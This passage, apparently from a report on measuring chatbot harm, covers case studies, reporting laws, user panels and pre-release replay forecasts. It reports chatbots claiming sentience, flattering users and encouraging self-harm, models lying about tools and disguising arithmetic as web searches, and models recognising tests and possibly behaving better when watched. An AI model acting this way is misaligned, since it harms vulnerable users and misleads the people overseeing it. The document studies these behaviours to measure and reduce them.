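Each phase would call for a different response, from watching for early signs to requiring audits. The labels could help a regulator that has to act before anyone has measured the rate. But when the researchers assigned phases automatically, the phases based on the database matched those based on official collision records in only 15% of months, barely more than the 10% expected by chance. They argue that people who know the industry can do better, and show how they would interpret the self-driving incidents. They didn't test whether independent experts would reach the same conclusions. The third phase is also hard to identify without knowing how much use has grown, and for chatbots that often means relying on the developer's figures.

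### What 19 chat logs can show

Moore and colleagues' study of delusional conversations is what doctors call a *case series*, a detailed description of patients with the same condition. Some of the 19 people answered a survey that the researchers publicised online and through the media between September 2025 and January 2026. Others shared their logs through the Human Line Project, which first removed identifying details. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and corroborated the events.

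The logs show how these conversations developed, which a short complaint couldn't. In 18 of the 19, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. In 37.5% of its messages, it told users that they or their ideas had great significance. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. One user had the chatbot write a ritual text to preserve its personality, then pasted the text into new conversations and kept refining it. A grader that reads one conversation at a time could easily miss harm that develops across several.

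The results are less certain for rare events. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 of the logged messages, and the paper gives two different figures, 33% and 17%, for how often the chatbot then encouraged or assisted violence.

The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so it would be circular to conclude from the study that heavy chatbot use leads to delusions. The study also had no comparison group. Flattery and similar behaviour appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but it might be just as common in the logs of heavy users who come to no harm. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but that may be because users who are attached to a chatbot talk to it for longer.

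A developer could address the second problem with a *case-control study*. For each user who reported harm, it would select several others who had used the chatbot about as much over the same period, then compare how often each group received flattering replies. This could show that flattering replies are associated with harm, but it still wouldn't show how many users are harmed. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised data on such cases with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

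### Laws that require companies to report

Lawmakers can make some reporting compulsory. They then have to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who has to file it and who may see it, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) explain in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Three laws apply to developers of the most powerful models:

| Law | Which models | Deadline for reporting | Applies from |
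|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The largest developers' most powerful models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

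The definitions of an incident matter more than the deadlines. The EU law covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, so it could cover a suicide that a chatbot had encouraged. California's law mainly covers stolen models, loss of control over a model, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a single suicide would probably not qualify.

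A separate California law requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number measures how often the chatbot detected distress and responded to it, not how often it did harm. It could rise because an operator improved its safeguards, or fall because the chatbot failed to notice that users were suicidal.

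Compulsory reporting works well for self-driving cars because the company knows when one of its cars has crashed. A chatbot developer often doesn't know when a user has died, so it can't report the death.

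## Follow a fixed panel of users or sites

In *sentinel surveillance*, investigators choose a group of people or sites in advance, watch all of them closely and continuously, and generalise from what they see, rather than relying on whoever decides to report harm. Because they know how many people they are watching, they can calculate a rate. They can also ask those people what happened afterwards.

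### Two meanings of "sentinel"

A sentinel site is usually a clinic or hospital that records every case of a particular disease among its patients. For example, a few dozen family doctors might count everyone who comes in with flu symptoms each week. If the count doubles, flu is probably spreading elsewhere too. But the doctors' rate applies to the whole country only if their patients resemble the rest of the population.

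The FDA's Sentinel System instead uses records that health insurers, healthcare systems and academic medical centres already hold. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* describes the process:

1. Each organisation, or *data partner*, converts its records of diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions into one shared format, the *common data model*. It removes or masks patients' identities as it does so.
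2. A program checks the converted data for gaps and contradictions. Staff at a coordinating centre compare the results with the previous batch and ask the partner to explain anything odd.
3. When the FDA has a question about a drug, the centre sends every partner the same program.
4. Each partner runs the program on its own computers and returns the results, typically as summary counts.
5. The centre combines the counts to get a rate for a much larger group of patients than any one partner has.

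The patients' records never leave the partner's own systems, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), pioneered weekly checks using health records. By 2015, it was monitoring all new childhood vaccines this way, according to *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015).

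An early trial of the Datalink's methods gave the wrong answer. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the team compared two types of whooping cough vaccine, expecting more seizures after the older type but finding fewer. The recorded seizure rate had changed over time, most likely because the clinics had got better at collecting data. A chatbot panel would have the same problem if its grader improved halfway through.

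### A signal that the FDA dismissed too soon

The FDA approved dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, in October 2010. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) describes an unusually high rate of reports of serious and fatal bleeding over the following months, higher than the rate for warfarin, the older alternative.

The FDA used Mini-Sentinel, the pilot version of its system, to find out how often patients actually bled. Data partners received the query on 1 August 2012, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Mini Sentinel Modular Program Report*. The query counted bleeds among new users of dabigatran or warfarin who had a common heart-rhythm disorder. New users of dabigatran had 1.6 gastrointestinal bleeds per 100,000 days, and new users of warfarin had 3.5, according to the NHS's *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and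 Drug Administrations Mini-Sentinel*.

In November, the FDA (2012) announced that bleeding rates did not appear to be higher with dabigatran. Journal Watch (2013) reported that FDA officials blamed "stimulated reporting", meaning that doctors are especially alert to the side effects of a new drug.

This reassurance was only partly right. The FDA (2014) later studied more than 134,000 Medicare patients and adjusted for many differences between the patients taking each drug. Dabigatran users had a 66% lower rate of bleeding in the brain but a 28% higher rate of major gastrointestinal bleeding. Pooled clinical trials had also found more gastrointestinal bleeding with dabigatran.

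The Mini-Sentinel analysis included only about 10,600 dabigatran users and didn't allow such careful adjustment. Its patients were also younger on average, and dabigatran's risk of gastrointestinal bleeding relative to warfarin's increases with age. The FDA thought this might explain the difference. Knowing the denominator had removed the bias from uneven reporting, but the patients taking the two drugs still weren't comparable. A regulator comparing two chatbots could likewise mistake a difference between their users for a difference between the chatbots.

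Active surveillance can also support a signal. For example, analyses that included Datalink data backed up the early reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, according to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*.

### Check every week without raising false alarms

If a developer tests every week whether harm has increased, using the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every test. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* puts that chance at 14% after five tests of accumulating data, 19% after 10 and 32% after 50. A developer that tested weekly for a year would therefore have roughly a one-in-three chance of a false alarm.

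The Datalink avoids this with the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT. At each check, the test compares how well two explanations fit all the data so far. One is that events are occurring at the expected rate, and the other is that they are occurring at whatever higher rate fits best. If c is the number of events so far and μ is the number expected, the score is

score = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

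The score is zero if c is no higher than μ. The investigators decide in advance how long to monitor, measured by the number of events they would expect if the rate hadn't increased. They then set a boundary that, without an increase, the score would have a 5% chance of crossing at any point during monitoring. Kulldorff and Silva calculated these boundaries exactly. The boundary is 2.85 if monitoring ends after one expected event and 4.07 if it ends after 200, because the score is more likely to cross a given boundary by chance when monitoring lasts longer.

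A panel of 5,000 of the example service's million users would receive 0.5% of its 700 weekly harmful replies, or an average of 3.5. At that rate, 200 expected events take about 57 weeks, so the boundary for just over a year of monitoring is 4.07. Here is what would happen if the rate doubled and the panel received exactly seven harmful replies a week:

| Week | Expected so far | Observed so far | Score |
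|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 7 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 21 | 4.06 |
| 4 | 14 | 28 | 5.41 |

The score just misses the boundary in week 3 and crosses it in week 4. Kulldorff and Silva found that tests often work better if they can't raise an alarm until a minimum number of events have occurred. They suggest a minimum of three to six. With a minimum of three, the boundary falls to 3.86, and the same data would cross it in week 3. Smaller increases take longer to detect. If harm rose by half instead of doubling, the original test would take about nine weeks on average to detect it.

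The boundary protects only against false alarms caused by chance. If the true average had always been 4.5 harmful replies a week but the developer had estimated it at 3.5, the test would very probably raise an alarm within the year even though the average had not changed. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests also assume that old data stay the same. A developer would break that assumption by regrading past conversations or letting panel members delete them.

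An alarm is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove harm. In January 2023, the CDC announced that the Vaccine Safety Datalink had detected a possible increase in strokes among people aged 65 and over after a COVID-19 booster. No other monitoring system found the increase, and the signal faded over eight weeks, according to *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines*.

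### Three ways to do this for chatbots

Hospitals and schools could act as sentinel sites, recording every harmful reply on the accounts they provide. Twenty schools with 500 users each would record about seven a week if their pupils received harmful replies at the example service's average rate. The actual count would probably be lower, because a pupil is unlikely to discuss suicidal thoughts on a school account. Schools would also have to grade the conversations systematically, since staff would otherwise learn only of failures that somebody showed them.

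A regulator could also copy the FDA's system and run the same query at several chatbot companies. The companies would agree on a shared format for data such as the date, the model version and the user's age group. Each would run the same grader on its own logs and return the number of conversations, users and flags. This would remove many of the differences in definitions and units that make the companies' published rates incomparable.

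However, Sentinel can count diagnoses that doctors have already recorded, and chat logs have no such labels. A shared grader may also make more mistakes on one company's chatbot than on another's, so people would still need to check a sample at each company. Anyone who used chatbots from three companies would appear in all three companies' counts.

Researchers can bypass the companies by asking users to donate their chat histories. ChatGPT, for example, lets users export all their conversations. A panel of donors can cover every chatbot its members use, but it is limited to people who agree to take part.

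### An audit of 179,057 donated conversations

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, September 2026) shows that large donations of chat histories are feasible. It analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, whose donated histories Zaman and Garimella also studied. The underlying data came from 1,252 people on Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026).

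The volunteers exported their complete ChatGPT histories, some dating back to December 2022. They received a fixed payment that was at least the local minimum wage for the time the work was expected to take. A script in each volunteer's browser removed names and contact details before the upload. The volunteers consented to research use and could withdraw, and the researchers promised never to publish the raw conversations. The researchers have released only labels for each conversation, such as its topic and month, but other academics can apply to see some of the text.

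Zaman and Hoque measured privacy risks, not harmful replies. Using an open model on their own computers, they found personal health information in about 21% of conversations (they report 21.3%, but their detailed counts add up to 21.1%). About 3.6% posed a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because they named a clinic or disclosed a stigmatised condition. ChatGPT had also saved 7,051 facts about 766 of the users to its memory, and more than 95% of the time the user hadn't explicitly asked it to.

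The health figure may be too high because the researchers told the model to assume that anyone who mentioned a symptom or drug was describing their own health unless they said otherwise. Two researchers checked 200 of the model's labels and agreed with 94%, but they drew the sample from across the categories, so that figure doesn't measure its accuracy on typical conversations. The model also couldn't handle Nigerian languages such as Hausa.

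The researchers deleted ChatGPT's replies before the analysis, so they couldn't measure how often it did harm. The donated files did contain the replies, and another team could grade them with the donors' consent. If one conversation in 10,000 contained encouragement of self-harm, as at the example service, the whole collection would include only about 18 cases. Even if those cases were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 11 to 28. Several years of history from more than a thousand people would therefore give only a rough estimate.

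### What 5,000 panel members would show

Panel members at the example service would hold about 35,000 conversations a week. The model grader from earlier, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, would flag about 38 of them, including three harmful ones. One person could read all 38 in under an hour. In a year the panel would receive about 182 harmful replies. If each went to a different person, the margin of error on the rate would be about ±15%.

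The panel would work very badly if the harm were concentrated among a few users. Suppose the same 70 users each receive 10 harmful replies every week. A random panel of 5,000 has about a 70% chance of including none of them, and would then record no harmful replies. It has about a 25% chance of including exactly one, who would receive about 520 harmful replies a year, nearly three times the expected number for the panel. No panel of this size could get close to the right answer, because the expected number of these users is about a third, and a panel can only include a whole number of them.

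Watching the panel for longer wouldn't help, because it would still contain the same people. The developer would need about 143,000 members to expect 10 of the 70. Concentration also violates the sequential test's assumption that events are independent. One member with 10 harmful replies a week would push the score over the boundary in week 2, although nothing had changed.

A developer could recruit more of the users who seem likely to be affected and give them less weight in the estimate. But an invitation might reveal that the developer had flagged someone's conversations. If the developer only wants to know the rate, a random sample from the full logs is better because it can include conversations from any of the developer's million users. A panel may be the only option for an outsider without access to those logs.

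### Volunteers differ from other users

Many people won't share their conversations even for money. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and paid them $4 each. Only 237 also shared their chats, for another $20. The study used a *Heckman selection model*, which estimates how likely each person was to share and adjusts the results accordingly. The model works best with a variable that affects whether people share but not the outcome, and such a variable can be hard to find.

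Letting people choose which conversations to donate adds another bias. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used 553 transcripts that users of Replika and Character.AI had chosen. Only 145 remained after the researchers removed those that were too short or were role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

Users' complete chat histories are a better source. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected them from 300 people and found an average of six turns per conversation. In WildChat, whose users shared their chats in return for free access to a chatbot, the average was 1.7, so harm that builds up slowly would be easy to miss.

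Weighting can correct for known differences between a panel and the rest of the users. In the four-country collection, 34% of the donors were women. If half of a service's users were women, each woman's data would need to count about 1.5 times and each man's about 0.76 times. This doesn't work when a group is almost absent from the panel. Only one of the 1,057 people in the audit was 65 or over, so no weight could make the results represent older users.

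Some of the most important differences between panel members and other users may be unrelated to age or gender. Suppose that people in distress, who receive half of the example service's harmful replies, are half as likely as others to join the panel. The panel would then receive an average of 2.6 harmful replies a week instead of 3.5, and the estimated rate would be 25% too low. A developer could detect this by comparing the panel's conversations with all conversations on the service. If users showed distress in 0.1% of all conversations but only 0.05% of the panel's, the developer could count each of the panel's distressed conversations twice. An outside researcher usually couldn't make this correction, because they wouldn't know how common distress is across all conversations.

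### People may behave differently when someone is watching

*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) warns that people use chatbots differently in experiments than in private, and that stigma discourages them from sharing their conversations. It therefore introduces a tool that analyses a person's ChatGPT or Claude history and shows them the results, which gives them a reason to donate their data. But the study recruited only people who regularly asked a chatbot about personal or subjective matters and had more than 50 past conversations.

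People who donate old conversations wrote them without knowing that researchers would read them, so the study couldn't have affected what they wrote. They could still delete embarrassing conversations before exporting the rest.

A panel that collects new conversations is more exposed to the problem. *Safety Nudges* (2026) used a browser extension to collect conversations over two weeks. It screened participants by asking whether they had a computer with Chrome and would use only one chatbot for study-related conversations. These conditions could change what people do, and a browser extension on a computer can't record conversations in a phone app.

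Researchers could test whether joining the panel changes what members discuss by asking them to donate their old conversations too. If a member discussed suicidal thoughts every month before joining and never did afterwards, the panel might be missing the conversations it was meant to observe. Researchers who read new conversations should also help a member who seems to be in danger, but the panel's outcomes would then be better than other users'.

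### New users can change the rate

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) show how a company can follow users over time without recruiting anyone. They studied 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, to follow people from roughly their first conversation. They then sampled about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and another group with 50 or more, because a simple random sample would have contained mostly occasional users.

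The study measured habits such as sentence length and the tasks people attempted, not harm. Individuals changed surprisingly little. The complexity of their messages rose by 6% to 10%, about a third of the change among Copilot users as a whole. Most of the overall change came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones.

A fixed panel can't detect changes that new users bring. Suppose the example service gains 200,000 users who are three times as likely as existing users to receive a harmful reply. They would add 420 harmful replies a week to the original 700, and the share of users affected would rise from 0.07% to 0.093%. A panel of existing users would show no change. The developer should add new users to the panel regularly and report their results separately. If harm rises only among new users, the chatbot itself probably hasn't become worse.

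### Ask people what happened next

A panel's main advantage is that researchers can find out whether anyone was hurt. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) tested a browser extension that asks users about a chatbot conversation straight after it ends. The extension asks again when it detects later email activity related to the same kind of task. Only eight people used it, for two weeks, so the study shows that the method is possible but provides little evidence about what it would find. For self-harm, researchers would have to choose the follow-up date themselves, since there would be no email activity to trigger the second set of questions.

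Researchers should send the questions to every member on the same schedule. A survey sent only to people who had received a harmful reply would warn them that something was wrong and might change what they did next. *Safety Nudges* used weekly surveys and a later follow-up. Researchers also need to find out why people stop answering, because members who were harmed may be the most likely to drop out.

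Suppose 182 panel members receive a harmful reply during the year, and nine of them injure themselves within a month. That is 5%, with a 95% interval from 2.6% to 9.1%. Many of these people were already in distress, so the chatbot didn't necessarily cause all nine injuries. Unlike a collection of reported cases, the panel also includes people in similar distress who received good replies. If 4% of them also injured themselves, the harmful replies may have made little difference. But with only 182 people in the first group, the panel could detect only a large effect and couldn't reliably distinguish 5% from 4%.

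Surveys can't reach panel members who have died, and others may not want to describe an injury. Members could agree to let researchers link their conversations to hospital and death records. Sentinel can already link its data to outside registries, including death records. A health insurer could invite its customers to donate their chat histories, and researchers could then compare the conversations with later diagnoses.

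People will sometimes share several kinds of data. Zaman and Garimella describe 212 Indian donors who gave their Google searches and YouTube histories as well as their ChatGPT conversations. Each extra source would make it easier to see what someone did after a conversation, but also easier to identify them.

Even with perfect links to death records, a panel of 5,000 people is too small to study suicide. At the US suicide rate, it would average fewer than one suicide a year. A study of all one million users of the example service would include far more deaths, but linking their records would require their consent or a law that allowed it.

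## Estimate rates by replaying real conversations

Logs, reports and panels measure harm from a chatbot that people already use. A developer has no live traffic to sample from a model it hasn't released, but it has conversations with the old model. In *deployment simulation*, the developer replays those conversations and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI has compared forecasts made this way with the rates it later measured in live use.

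### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody has defined yet.
4. Grade each reply using fixed instructions for each known behaviour. The share of replies flagged is the forecast.
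5. After release, use the same graders on the new model's real replies, and compare the two rates.

In the weighted sum from the first section, the live rate depends on how common each situation is and how often the model fails in it. Replay takes the mix of situations from recent traffic and measures how often the new model fails in each.

Suppose the example service has a new model that encourages self-harm in 2.5% of conversations with distressed users, down from 5%, and is otherwise the same. Replay would forecast a fall from 700 harmful replies a week to 525. But this forecast assumes that traffic stays the same. If the new model's warmer manner attracted twice as many distressed users, the live total would still be 700, even though replay had estimated the model's rates correctly.

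### How well the forecasts matched live rates

Williams and colleagues tested the method on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of forbidden content, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. They made forecasts for the last three releases, 60 in all. Here are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies:

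| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
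| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. In one of the best forecasts, the simulation predicted the new rate of lying about tools to within 5%, even though the rate tripled. But it did not predict that encouragement of emotional dependence would more than double.

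Williams and colleagues found that the simulation was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods covered the behaviour, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

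Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. Every model scored perfectly on that part of the test, so its results couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without those cases, the simulation was right in nine of the remaining 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven. Nine of the original 13 cases came from the two earlier releases, which the researchers forecast retrospectively. A forum post by Williams and colleagues presents the 92% as a result for GPT-5.4, which supplied only four cases.

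Forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that roughly separates common behaviours from rare ones will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's live rates.

Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same (p = 0.66). The simulation did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. Developers don't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't use the simulation only for those. But a developer who assumes no change will never foresee a problem like the rise in lying about tools.

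The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts also weakens the evidence. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results. The first set didn't significantly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The second set beat the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006), but the team later corrected a calculation error in that comparison, which raised the p-value to 0.047. Williams and colleagues caution against treating this last result as confirmatory.

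### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

*Calculator hacking* means using the web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to search for information. It appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT during these releases. The researchers later found it by running their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have used the audit to catch it before release.

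For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while reusing the old rate of 11.0 would have been too low by a factor of three. Chance can't explain an error this large, because OpenAI had about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations to replay. A rate of 35.2 would produce about 70 cases in that many conversations, and the forecast corresponds to about three.

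To find out what went wrong, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. This separates two kinds of error:

- **Environment error** is the gap between GPT-5.4's live rate and its rate when replaying GPT-5.4 conversations. The model and the conversations are the same, so the gap comes from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behave differently.
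- **Traffic error** is the gap between GPT-5.4's rates when replaying GPT-5.4 conversations and when replaying GPT-5.2 conversations. Only the conversations differ.

The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real product. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch OpenAI has since fixed. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a median environment error of only 1.2 times. But it couldn't fairly compare its published GPT-5.5 forecasts with live rates, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

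Traffic error may be harder to fix. For a typical behaviour, the live rate varied more from week to week within one release than it changed between releases. Users' behaviour may not be the only cause, because OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods. The researchers sampled conversations from a long stretch of past traffic, and now think the most recent ones might work better. The variation also affects the live rate used to check a forecast. For GPT-5.4, that rate came from two weeks in March, and a different fortnight might have made the forecast look better or worse.

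A developer can avoid some of these errors by replaying the same conversations with both the old and new models. If the simulation halves every rate, it might show a rise from 50 to 60 when the real rise is from 100 to 120, but both are increases of 20%. The approach fails if the simulation distorts one model's behaviour more than the other's. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5.6. It counted a change as significant if the p-value was below 0.1, without correcting for the number of behaviours it tested, so up to one in 10 unchanged behaviours could appear to have changed.

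Tools are especially difficult to simulate. Web pages change between the original conversation and the replay, and an unreleased model with access to live systems might cause the damage the developer is trying to predict. For coding agents, OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. In one test, a judge model had to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. With a basic simulator, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

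### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate its rate of harmful outputs in live use. According to OpenAI, evaluation awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved schoolwork or users trying out the model's abilities.

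This shows that someone looking for signs of a test can find them, but the model may not have been thinking about them at the time. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. That reasoning explicitly mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

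These results come from GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations. A new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and this mismatch may lead it to treat the conversation as a test. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. The new model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

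That matters because Astra also appeared to behave better, with 34 flags for serious misbehaviour against Sol's 73. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Some signs of test awareness may not be caused by the simulation. According to a reply to the forum post by Williams and colleagues, models sometimes suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, even in real use.

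### The forecast and the live rate share a grader

In this study, GPT-5 Thinking graded both the replayed and the real replies using the same instructions. A good match between the two rates therefore shows that the simulation reproduces whatever the grader flags, but the live rates are not independent measurements of harm.

The example service's model grader flags almost 11 times as many conversations as are actually harmful. The forecast could therefore match the measured live rate perfectly even if both were almost 11 times the true rate. If a new model doubled the true rate, the flagged rate would rise by only about 8%. The developer therefore has to correct for grader errors in both the replayed and the live replies.

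Replay can also introduce errors. OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations before using them. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI says this may cause responses to be wrongly flagged as containing fabricated facts, and may affect one model more than another. Comparing two models on the same conversations wouldn't remove that bias.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers can't usually replay a company's private conversations, but they can use WildChat. It contains about 1 million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to make public. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how well replaying WildChat conversations predicts live rates. They had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 conversations, then compared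 the rates of 19 behaviours in those replies with OpenAI's live rates.

The average error was roughly a factor of three for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Across all five models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to tell whether a new model has doubled the rate. In the main study by Williams and colleagues, predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

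Replaying WildChat conversations with a newer model can reveal faults that didn't exist when people wrote the conversations. In replays with GPT-5.1, calculator hacking appeared at about the same rate as in live use.

The predictions were much worse for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for the eight forms of misalignment, which include all six, so the two figures presumably come from different kinds of average. WildChat is a poor guide to these behaviours because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

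Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which can identify a statement as false even when the answer presents it as true. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning expressed doubt.

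Researchers can also use WildChat to compare different companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 prompts and used GPT-5.4 to check each reply for misalignment. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of those models were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97).

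Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same ranking with a second grader, but it was also an OpenAI model. The agreement with Petri is more reassuring, although both methods may mainly detect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. Neither ranking gives a live rate for the other companies' chatbots, because Sheahan and Carroll could check their predictions only against OpenAI's traffic.

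### Replaying conversations that harmed people

Few conversations in a random sample involve a user who is becoming delusional. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead replayed conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm, drawn from the same logs as the earlier study of delusional spirals. The researchers selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages and had other models answer each user message in turn. Each new reply followed the original conversation, not the model's own earlier replies. GPT-5.1 then graded the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.

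The researchers included GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies whose model was known. It did much better the second time:

| Kind of behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional, such as endorsing a delusion | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Claiming a relationship with the user | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Facilitating violence or self-harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

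One reason is that the researchers looked for excerpts in which the original chatbot had shown the behaviour often, then checked by hand that it was there. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in half of its replies to a certain message, and researchers keep only the conversations in which it did so. The rate in the saved replies will be 100% and the rate in the reruns about 50%, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

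The other reason is that the rerun left out parts of the real product. ChatGPT may have had standing instructions, memories of earlier conversations or a slightly different version of the model. To separate the two explanations, researchers could rerun the model on passages chosen at random from the same logs. Any remaining gap would come from the missing parts of the product, as with OpenAI's environment error.

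All the models tested had lower rates of these four kinds of behaviour than the original replies. For the same reasons, this doesn't prove they are safer than the chatbot these people used. The rerun of GPT-4o is a fairer baseline. It scored 50.3% for delusional behaviour, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These percentages are not rates in live use, because they come from the worst passages in the logs of 18 people. The grader also agreed with human labels only 78% of the time in the earlier study.

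Short excerpts can make a model look safer than it is. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies. The failure rate rose to 41.1% when Moore and colleagues added the 350 preceding messages. Most of the tests used short excerpts because removing personal details from such long histories isn't feasible, which also limits how much of this data outsiders can use.

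### Long conversations and very rare harms

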